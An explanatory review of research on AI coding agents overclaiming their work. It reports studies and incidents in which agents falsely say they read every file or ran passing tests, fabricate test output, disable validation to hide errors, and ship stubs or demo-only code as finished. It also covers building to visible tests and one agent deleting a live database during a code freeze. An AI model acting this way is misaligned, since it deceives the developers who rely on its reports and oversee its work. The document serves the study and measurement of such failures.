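A good reviewer can read selectively. In a payments service, the code that moves money deserves more attention than a list of currency names, which an experienced engineer might only skim. The 67.9% may therefore not be a measure of bad work. Selective reading doesn't excuse the overclaims, though, because an agent can read selectively and explain what it did. In another run of the release task, Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the remaining 120 or so with targeted searches, and the judge labelled that report an admission.

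The objection applies more strongly to the omissions. In one security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra saw text from 75 of the 100 files and listed the areas it had covered, such as authentication and data exports, without claiming to have read every file. It had fully read all four files that contained defects, though it reported only two of them. Some readers would consider its list an ordinary description of scope. Even if every omission were acceptable, 52.8% of the incomplete reviews would still contain a false statement that the agent had read everything.

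Some of the overclaims may be honest mistakes. A harness might cut off a long printout, for instance, and the agent might not notice.

### Differences between models

The share of incomplete reviews that came with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The four downloadable models fell between 65.0% and 85.1%. In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models did no better than weaker ones. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, a problem that greater capability would not fix.

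The ranking of models depends heavily on the rate used. In a separate set of runs without helpers, 75% of Opus 5's incomplete reviews contained an explicit overclaim, the highest share of the six models tested. But Opus 5 left only 28 of 100 reviews incomplete, so it made 21 explicit overclaims, the fewest of the six. Terra had the lowest share of explicit overclaims, at 40% of incomplete reviews, but it was misleading in 93% of them because it so often failed to mention that the review was incomplete. The Claude models in these runs always either disclosed a gap or denied it.

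Small differences between models are unreliable. Opus 5 worked without helpers in both the main evaluation and the separate runs, but it was misleading in 59% of its incomplete reviews in the main evaluation and 75% in the separate runs. The 75% figure is based on only 28 incomplete reviews, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 87%. For the downloadable models, the hosting company also affected the results. DeepSeek missed 61% of the planted defects when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did.

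### Do subagents help?

An agent that has to read 519 documents can hand parts of the work to subagents, which each read a share and report their findings. In the main evaluation, the agents could choose whether to do this. Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Opus 5 never did, possibly because of its harness. According to a user's July 2026 bug report, that version of Claude Code told Opus 5 to use subagents only on request.

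When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left a review incomplete, they explicitly overclaimed in 56% of the runs with subagents and 74% of the runs without. Delegation may have reduced overclaiming, but the tasks could also account for the difference, because the agents used subagents more on some tasks than on others.

Smyth and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,200 more runs. They told six models either to use subagents for substantial parts of the work or to do everything themselves, with otherwise identical instructions. Every agent complied. Each cell below gives the result without subagents, then with them.

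| Model | Incomplete reviews per 100 runs | Explicit overclaims, share of incomplete | Misleading reports, share of incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 61% → 60% | 61% → 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 75% → 83% | 75% → 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 65% → 82% | 65% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 → 22 | 72% → 64% | 95% → 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 → 64 | 40% → 23% | 93% → 100% |
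| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 → 24 | 64% → 50% | 96% → 100% |
| All six | 57 → 33 | 61% → 50% | 81% → 94% |

Subagents improved the reviews. The average share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents were no more honest about it. The apparent benefit for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 also disappeared. Their combined share of explicit overclaims in incomplete reviews was 63% without subagents and 66% with them.

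To test whether such changes could be due to chance, the researchers fitted two statistical models to each family's results, one that took account of delegation and one that did not. They compared the fits using

*G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with delegation − log-likelihood without it)*

G² uses log-likelihood to compare how well models with and without a delegation effect fit the data. If delegation had no effect, G² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It was 19.10 for the increase in misleading reports among the Claude models' incomplete reviews, so that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT models' reports were already misleading in nearly every incomplete review without delegation, which left little room for an increase.

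These percentages can seem too bleak because they leave out the reviews that subagents made complete. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs, or from 46% to 31%, so users would receive fewer of them if they required subagents. However, admissions fell from 66 to 12, so users would hardly ever learn about the remaining gaps.

The remaining gaps were also smaller. The averages imply that an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files without subagents and 8% with them. Agents might be less inclined to mention a small gap, but in the main evaluation, the amount they read made little difference to how often they claimed a complete review. Another possibility, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the main agent often doesn't know about the gap. It relies on its subagents' reports, and a subagent that skipped ten files may not have mentioned it.

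### What the agents missed

The planted defects show whether unread files matter to the person who asked for the review. For each defect, Smyth and colleagues recorded every file and line needed to recognise it. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it reported nothing once they had removed the defect. When the evidence was spread over several files, they also checked that the model needed all of them. Any defect missed in a review was therefore one that a model could find when given only the relevant files.

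Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The table gives the share of defects missed in the main evaluation.

| Type of run | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

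The agents that admitted gaps in their reviews missed the most defects. Smyth and colleagues partly attribute this to the proof review, where admissions were more common and defects were harder to find. Users therefore can't take an honest report as a sign of a thorough review, but they can learn from it that defects may remain in the unread files.

The researchers emphasise a different comparison, which is that overclaiming agents missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). This figure has the same weakness as the one for admissions, because it pools five tasks of unequal difficulty. A hypothetical example shows how much that could matter. Suppose agents miss 20% of the defects in an easy task and 70% in a hard one, whatever they claim about their reading. Suppose also that three-quarters of the defects in overclaiming runs belong to the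 hard task, but only a quarter of those in complete runs do. The pooled miss rates are then

*Overclaiming runs: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%*

*Complete runs: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 20% = 32.5%*

The ratio is again 1.8, although overclaiming made no difference within either task. The mix of models could distort the comparison in the same way, since some models both overclaim more and find fewer defects than others. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task would avoid both problems.

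The mix probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Agents almost never reported a defect without seeing the evidence, and an overclaiming agent has by definition left files unread. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but 1.8 is not a reliable estimate of its size. It is also a ratio of defects missed, so it doesn't mean that an overclaiming run was 1.8 times as likely to miss at least one.

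A model can read every file and still make a false claim about what it checked, which a count of files opened cannot detect. In a follow-up on the proof task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with the defective proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. It also wrote that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step had a justification, although one step, the faulty one, had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it without checking the text in the file.

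### From five tasks to everyday work

Twenty runs per task give a fairly good picture of how a model behaves on these five reviews, but little evidence of how it would behave on others. The tasks are also not a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, and they chose large sets of files with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. This probably raised the rates for every model. They acknowledge that testing on Opus may also have biased the results against Claude, but Opus 5 still had the lowest share of misleading reports.

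The artificial setting could also have lowered the rates. Agents may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so the researchers worded the tasks like ordinary requests.

Studies of real programming sessions give very different rates of misreporting. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, although Zhang added sessions from the research organisation Transluce. Much of the gap is probably because Yang and colleagues counted even faulty technical explanations, while Zhang counted only severe cases. OverclaimBench measures something narrower than either study, and only in long reviews that encourage an agent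 to skip files.

In real sessions, developers can also notice the problem. Yang and colleagues found that once a developer had challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. Developers can challenge a claim when they see that a program is broken, but an unread file produces no error message. The harness has the trajectory, so it could attach a list of the files the agent never opened without needing a judge.

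Such a list would not catch every misleading report. In one session that Zhang examined, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It failed to convert one and deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, then told the developer, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted.

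## Coding agents that say the tests pass

A software test is a small program that runs part of a project's code and compares the result with the correct one. Developers collect tests into a suite that they can run with a single command. "All tests pass" should be easier to check than "I read every file", because the trajectory includes the command and its output. But an agent can claim that the tests pass without running them, and even if they do pass, that may not support what the agent says about its work.

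### How the claim can mislead

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong price when a customer uses two discount codes on one order. The project has 40 tests.

| What the agent did before writing "all tests pass" | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Read the test files without running them | Nobody knows whether the tests pass |
| Ran only the six tests for discounts | The change broke a payment test |
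| Ran all 40 tests, then edited the code again | The result belongs to an earlier version |
| Changed a test so that it expects the wrong price | The suite no longer detects the fault |
| Ran all 40 tests on the final code | No test uses two codes on one order |

A coding agent that says the tests pass without having run them is overclaiming, though its code may work. The statement can also be true when the task is unfinished. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a checkout page that charges the wrong price when a customer uses two discount codes. If the agent changes a test to make it pass, or if no test covers two codes, the log will show that the tests passed, but customers will still pay the wrong price.

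*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that wrote "All tests pass" in its closing message without having run any tests. The session log contained 12 actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files. Such a search can show what the tests expect, but not whether the code meets those expectations.

An agent can also run a check but discard part of the result. In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks for formatting problems and common errors, and kept only the summary line of its output. The line gave the number of files checked and listed no fixes, so the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages.

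In another session, the agent pushed a fix and wrote that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on was real, but its output listed an earlier version of the code. The new version had not started yet.

Agents sometimes hide an error instead of fixing it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that had to resolve a type mismatch, in which code supplies one kind of data where another is needed. The agent disabled the validation code that raised the error and left a note to fix it later. The paper reports 13 such incidents, in which an agent masked an error or a failing test.

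The merge button on GitHub, a site for hosting code, can be green before any test has started. Many teams have GitHub run their tests automatically before anyone merges a change. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the button is green for a few seconds before GitHub registers those tests as required, and that Claude began submitting changes and merging them within those seconds.

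### Real passes that prove too little

Some of the clearest cases in Yang and colleagues' data involve tests that the agent ran and reported correctly. One agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging on startup. The agent tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the developer that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung again on the next try. The test had missed the problem because it did not use the real program's services.

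Another agent had to make sure a database kept the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent wrote "All tasks complete." But neither test covered tables whose key already had the new form, and for those tables the code stopped before restoring the indexes.

A third agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, which no test of the code could have revealed. The pull request (the proposed change the developer was waiting for) therefore still showed conflicts.

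Yang and colleagues counted 21 claims that misreported the outcome of a check, or 6% of the 339 claims that agents retracted after an objection. In 56 (17%), the agent treated a real edit, operation or limited check as proof that something else worked. The second group covers more than tests, but it suggests that developers who only ask whether the agent really ran the tests will miss many misleading reports.

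The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because a claim entered it only if a developer noticed a problem. A plugin that hangs is hard to overlook, but if an agent never ran the tests and the code happened to work, the developer had little reason to object.

### User reports and incidents

Some failures become widely known. Al Hasan and Biswas cite one in which Replit's agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze. Most failures appear only in a product's issue tracker, where users post bugs and complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Three of the failure categories concern false reports. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

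| Category | Example involving tests | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: a claim to have done something, without evidence | "I ran the tests", when no test ran | 86 (15.7%) |
| Fabrication: a claim backed by invented evidence | A made-up test log | 53 (9.7%) |
| False assurance: flawed or unchecked work presented with authority | Untested code described as ready for release | 50 (9.1%) |

One incident can belong to several categories, so adding the counts would include some incidents more than once. The category names describe what the agents wrote, not what they intended.

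In one of these incidents, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. This is the same kind of falsehood as an invented test result, because the agent cited a check whose real output would have contradicted its claim.

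The percentages are shares of confirmed complaints, so they can't be used as failure rates. Users open issues when something goes wrong, so issue trackers don't show how often agents report their tests correctly. A popular product will also attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults. The counts also depend on how incidents are classified. Al Hasan and Biswas list 53 incidents of fabrication in their main classification, but when they separately classified what the agents did, they counted 60 cases of fabrication in bug fixing alone.

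In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes clicking "Accept all" to approve an agent's changes. The tool wrote no files to disk, but the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reported success and gave test results for code that was not on the disk. When confronted, the agent said it had fallen into a "simulated success loop" and mistaken a shadow copy of the files for the real ones. A single report like this can show that a failure is possible and what it looks like, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

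That explanation may be right, but the agent gave it in reply to an accusation, and it is no more trustworthy than the test results. The harness clearly contributed, because its button failed to save anything. If the harness also showed the agent a copy in which the files existed, some of the agent's statements could have been honest mistakes, though invented test output would be harder to excuse.

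Users often propose causes they cannot test. Jibleanu reports in *Fake Done* that the title of issue 2969 in Claude Code's tracker attributes lies and fabricated results to the product's system instructions, the standing directions the harness gives the model. Testing that idea would require running the same tasks with and without those instructions. Jibleanu, who sells a tool for checking agents' edits, also describes a case of his own. Claude told him it had updated all eight places where his code used a function, but there were twelve, and the four it missed brought down his live service that night.

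### Developers' objections in 20,574 sessions

Records of ordinary sessions avoid some of these problems because they include work that nobody complained about in public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 60% of the sessions came from agents built into code editors, and most of the rest came from command-line agents such as Claude Code.

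The study looked for episodes of "misalignment", defined as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed episodes with supporting quotations, then rejected those that the quotations did not support in a second pass. This left 16,118 of the 29,896 proposed episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%.

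The model then labelled each episode by type, and 22.58% received the label "inaccurate self-reporting". In one episode with that label, a developer asked an agent to confirm item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, and one session can contain several. If every one of them had occurred in a different session, the share of sessions affected would be

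*3,640 / 20,574 = 17.7%*

The true share of sessions with a recorded episode of this kind is at most that figure. But the share with a false report could be higher, because the method finds only those that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat. It misses cases where the developer fixed the code without objecting or never discovered the fault.

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 27% of misalignment episodes with command-line agents, against 20% with agents in editors. But misalignment of all kinds was much rarer on the command line (0.051 episodes per developer message, against 0.132), so false reports could still be less frequent there.

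Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment per message fell. False reports could therefore have become less frequent even as their share grew. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, the number of false reports would drop from 20 to 15. The increase in share is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant within either group of agents taken separately. Part of the overall increase may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions.

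The absence of a test command in a log proves that no test ran only if the log records every command. In 36% of the episodes rejected during filtering, GPT-5.4 had flagged an agent for skipping a step that the agent could have taken outside the recorded conversation.

### What a closing message leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined fuller logs from the SWE-chat collection, covering 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They compared the agent's final message with the logged actions in the 5,115 sessions where this was possible, and found that the message referred to 9.4% of the actions on average.

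That figure mainly shows how brief the messages are. A typical session had 59 actions, while a typical message made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even four honest, well-chosen claims could therefore cover only about 7% of the actions. If an agent writes "I updated all twelve callers", the method counts one action as mentioned and eleven as left out. A brief message can still be accurate, and a developer may prefer not to read about all 59 actions.

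Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were false, but the attempt failed. They matched claims to the log by file name or command where they could, and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decide whether any action supported the rest. They then judged by hand 99 of the claims the model had assessed, without seeing its answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
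|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each of them answered "supported", they would have agreed on 45% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was

*κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185*

This is far too low for the model's verdicts to be useful. The model also accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, while rejecting only 7 that the person accepted. Across all the sessions, the method had classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that the true share is probably higher. The person rejected 64% of the claims in the sample, but that isn't a better estimate, because the sample contained only claims that the simple matching rules couldn't settle, and these were chosen to cover the model's different verdicts.

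The rejected claims share a pattern to look for, in which an agent reports a result without taking the action that would have produced it. One claim involved a test suite that never ran. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes when the log contained no push, and in a third, the agent announced a new pull request after only inspecting existing test runs.

### Reporting the plan instead of the work

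Agents often announce a plan such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests." If the agent never gets to the tests, it might still write its final message as though the plan had gone ahead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested for this by reducing the plan, the log and the report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated

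*repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report*

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

In a made-up case, an agent plans to read, write and execute, but only reads and writes. It reports, "I updated the handler and all tests pass", which is coded as write and execute. Both reported actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

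The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. In general, though, reports did not resemble plans more than logs, as the median difference was zero.

Some of that correlation follows from the formula. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the entire plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. Whatever the agent writes, repair can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, so the two measures tend to rise together.

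The action types are also too broad to identify false claims about tests. In the session where the agent only searched the test files, those searches could count as executing commands, just as a test run would. Agents may plausibly be reporting planned tests as completed ones, and the data are compatible with this, but checking it directly would require comparing planned test runs with the test commands in the log.

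These session studies don't independently confirm one another. Yang and colleagues, Zhang, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich all used SWE-chat, which also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. The retracted claims in Yang and colleagues' study came from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the SWE-chat sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, so those sessions are of little use for comparing products.

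### Experiments with hidden tests

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of written rules, kept some tests hidden from them, and ran those tests after the agents had finished. For two of the agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the author could also read the tool calls automatically. These two ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps of the experiment.

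There was also little sign of tampering. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and the agent's version of the project never passed when the original tests failed.

The author nevertheless confirmed 13 overclaims. In one, an agent running in the OpenCode harness reported that its one test passed, but its work failed all three hidden tests. In another, Codex CLI began its message by saying it had implemented both functions, then disclosed that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing. Its work also failed the only hidden test. A developer who skimmed that message for "implemented" would be misled, though some readers would call the message honest because it discloses the failure.

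*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared final messages with command logs for 14 combinations of model and harness. Each combination completed 18 runs, three for each of six small scenarios. Several scenarios offered a shortcut that looked like finished work. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, which most of the combinations never did.

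A separate count covered three reporting faults: saying that tests pass when the agent had run none, not mentioning a destructive command, and editing files but saying almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI committed at least one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the other agents had none. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (about 13% to 51% for Gemini CLI and 3% to 33% for Claude Code), so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The count also doesn't separate invented test results from the other two faults.

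Both experiments suggest that agents rarely claim a pass without running anything when the task is small and the tests are easy to run. But in real projects, a test suite may take an hour or need a password that the agent lacks, and the agent may have made dozens of edits since the last run.

### Checking the claim against the log

A harness can easily detect some of these misleading reports because it records every command in order. It could check whether the full test suite ran without errors after the last edit to the code. In the discount example, this check would catch the agent that ran no tests, the one that ran six, and the one that edited the code after testing. The developer could discover that the agent had changed an expected price by comparing the test files before and after the work, although some such changes are legitimate.

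Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a similar feature for the screen where developers read an agent's report. It would mark any claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", if the log contains no action that could have verified it.

For less standard claims, a harness could use a language model such as Yang and colleagues' detector. In their test data, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

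The detector can be too strict. One agent ran an installation command that normally creates a particular file, then reported that the command had created it. The file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded, but the detector flagged the report because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. An agent trained to satisfy such a detector might waste time checking things that are already clear.

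One developer's plugin hung on startup after passing its test. The test ran after the plugin was rebuilt, and the agent reported the result accurately, so checking the log would not have revealed the fault. To find it, the agent would have had to start the plugin in the program it was built for, as the developer did a moment later.

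## Placeholder code and partial features delivered as finished work

Programmers often put a placeholder, called a stub, where part of a program will go, so that they can work on something else first. A stub does no harm while everyone knows about it. But if an agent leaves one in and hands over the program as finished, the user may not find out until someone needs the missing part.

### Four kinds of placeholder

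Suppose a shop wants a page where staff can see current orders, work out the postage, download the orders as a spreadsheet and cancel an order. An agent delivers a page built on this code:

```jsx
function postage(order) {
  return 4.99;
}

function downloadOrders(orders) {
  // ... build the spreadsheet and save it ...
}

const orders = [
  { id: 1001, customer: "Jane Smith", total: 32.50 },
  { id: 1002, customer: "John Doe", total: 18.00 },
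];

const CancelButton = () => <button>Cancel order</button>;
```

The code runs without errors, but none of the four features works:

- The postage function returns a fixed value. It passes a test with a small parcel that really does cost £4.99 to send, and only a second test with a heavier parcel would expose it.
- In the download function, a comment stands in for the code. Doing nothing doesn't cause an error, so a test that only checks whether the function runs will pass.
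- The orders are simulated data. Two invented customers look more convincing in a screenshot than an empty list would, and staff will notice only when a real order fails to appear.
- The cancel button has nothing behind it. It looks like any other button, so a tester has to click it and then check whether the order still stands.

Simulated data isn't always a fault. The instructions for generating imitation websites in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) call for realistic mock data but rule out buttons and other controls that do nothing. The shop's staff needed real orders, so for them, invented orders meant the work was unfinished.

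### The "lazy" GPT-4 Turbo of late 2023

In late November 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had started refusing some requests or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it (Matsakis, 2023, *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*). Many of the complaints were about incomplete code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix.

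The developer of aider, a coding assistant that applies a model's edits to files, built a benchmark to measure the problem. A typical lazy edit contained a comment such as "…include original method body…" in place of the code. If a tool applies that edit literally, the comment replaces working code and the program loses existing functionality.

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks drawn from nine Python projects. Each one asks the model to take a function out of a larger block of code, called a class, and make it stand alone. This is essentially cutting and pasting, but the functions are long enough to tempt a model into abbreviating them. A program then checks four things:

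1. The edited file is still valid Python.
2. The function now exists outside the class.
3. The function has about as many nodes in its syntax tree as before. A syntax tree breaks code down into its parts and leaves out comments, so replacing code with a comment makes the tree smaller.
4. The class is still there and has shrunk by about the size of the function.

GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and wrote lazy comments in 12 tasks when it used aider's existing edit format, in which the model writes a passage to find and its replacement. The developer then switched to unified diffs, which mark removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The pass rate rose to 61%, and lazy comments appeared in only four tasks.

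About 36 more tasks passed, but only eight fewer contained lazy comments, so most of the improvement in the pass rate must have come from something other than reduced laziness, such as edits that no longer failed to apply. The "3X" figure is also rough because it compares counts of only 12 and four.

Aider argues that lazy comments dropped because programs usually process diffs, so a model writing one is less likely to leave informal notes for a human reader. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that the harness can affect how much code a model omits. Scores fell in both formats when the prompt included popular emotional appeals, saying that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000.

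In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* introduced a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness", in which the model doesn't complete a task. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive was also optimistic. But a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, reported that aider's follow-up test had found the new model lazier than its predecessor.

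Length seems to have been a large part of the problem. *LLMigrate* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate programs from the language C into Rust. The model skipped or replaced a substantial part of the code in 1.67% of translations under 200 lines, and in 47.4% of those of about 700 lines. Longer code offers more chances to skip something, but that alone can't explain the increase. If the short pieces averaged 100 lines and the risk per line stayed the same, the figure for 700 lines would be only

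*1 − (1 − 0.0167)⁷ = 11%*

Translating one function at a time greatly reduced the omissions. However, these tests used single requests to a model, while an agent can write a long file in several steps and go back to fill in what it left out.

### Apps that look finished

More recent studies describe agents delivering apps that start and look right but have parts that do nothing. These gaps are harder to see than those in 2023, when a ChatGPT user could usually spot the comment where code was missing. None of these studies repeats aider's measurement, so they don't show whether omitted code has become rarer.

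*VISTA* (2026) tested 12 systems on building apps from visual designs. A program tried the controls in the finished web apps and found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the apps it scored.

That sounds worse than it may be, because a single dead control is enough to count. If an app has 45 controls and each has a 5% chance of being dead, the chance of finding at least one is

*1 − 0.95⁴⁵ = 90%*

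The program may also have missed some responses, such as a change that happens out of sight. A user can therefore expect something broken in almost every app, but the 90.1% figure doesn't measure how much of each app is broken or what the agents claimed about the apps.

In *UI2App* (2026), GPT-5.4 built a document editor whose page was a static block that did not accept typing. Of six versions of a language quiz, one worked, one worked partly, and four were static. All six showed the same answer tiles and button, so the working one could not be identified from a screenshot.

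Agents can also leave features partly finished in ways that a developer discovers only by using them. Yang and colleagues found that 110 of the 339 retracted claims they studied (32%) described something as complete or correct when an identifiable part was missing or wrong, the largest of their 11 groups. In one session, a developer wanted users to choose a domain from a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, then wrote, "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

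Another agent raised a service's search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the developer to search again to see all the results. The page still requested only 100 results per search, so the new limit had no effect. These agents had done real work, and a developer who looked only at the changed files would have found what the agents reported.

Some placeholders are labeled. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 code comments in which developers admitted to problems in code that involved AI. In 17, the code lacked intended functionality, and in another 17, it still needed testing or its tests were unfinished. Like bug reports, these comments show only the gaps that somebody noticed.

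### A library that the demo never used

An agent can also pass every test without building what the user asked for. In an experiment in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), agents received a working data table written for React, a framework for building web pages. They had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library of reusable parts that other programmers could add to their own apps. The instructions explicitly ruled out delivering it as one big demo.

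The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers scored the agents' work with 222 tests of how the table behaved. A component does nothing visible until an app uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo app that was supposed to get its table from the library.

In some runs, the agents could use the tests while they worked. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Each cell below covers three runs.

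| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passed 165–189; library used in all three | Passed 148–173; library used in all three |
| Yes, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | Passed 222 each time; library used in all three | Passed 161, 221 and 222; library bypassed in two |
| Yes, without the warning | Passed 222 each time; library bypassed in two | Passed 221–222; library bypassed in all three |

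The agents without access had instructions to stop when they believed the work was complete and correct. All six stopped with between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours missing. They had written small tests of their own, but none had tried the table in a browser as a user would.

When agents had access to the tests, they scored nearly perfectly in every run except one, in which GPT-5.5 never ran the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo, and the library's version of that feature was missing or unused.

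Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, so the demo could not have been using the library's resizing code. The same replacement in a Claude run broke 12 of the 29 tests.

The problem was not apparent from the closing messages. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had built the reusable parts of the table, including sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The table worked in the demo, but a programmer would have had to extract it before adding it to another app.

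With 18 runs of one task, the experiment can't show how common this is. The tests were sound, but they checked how the table behaved, not where its code was.

### Patches that pass tests but aren't ready to merge

Two METR studies compared test results with human reviewers' judgments of patches, which are sets of code changes submitted to a project. Maintainers merge the patches they approve into the project's official code.

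In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all of a task's hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

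| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four patches, so its 25% represents one patch. Still, problems outside core function were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

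In one of the tasks, the agent left a feature half finished. A user wanted Hypothesis, a project that generates sample data for tests, to support type aliases, which are new names for existing types of data. The agent's version handled an alias by looking up the type behind it, but ignored any rule that developers had registered for generating the alias's data. The human version checked for such a rule first.

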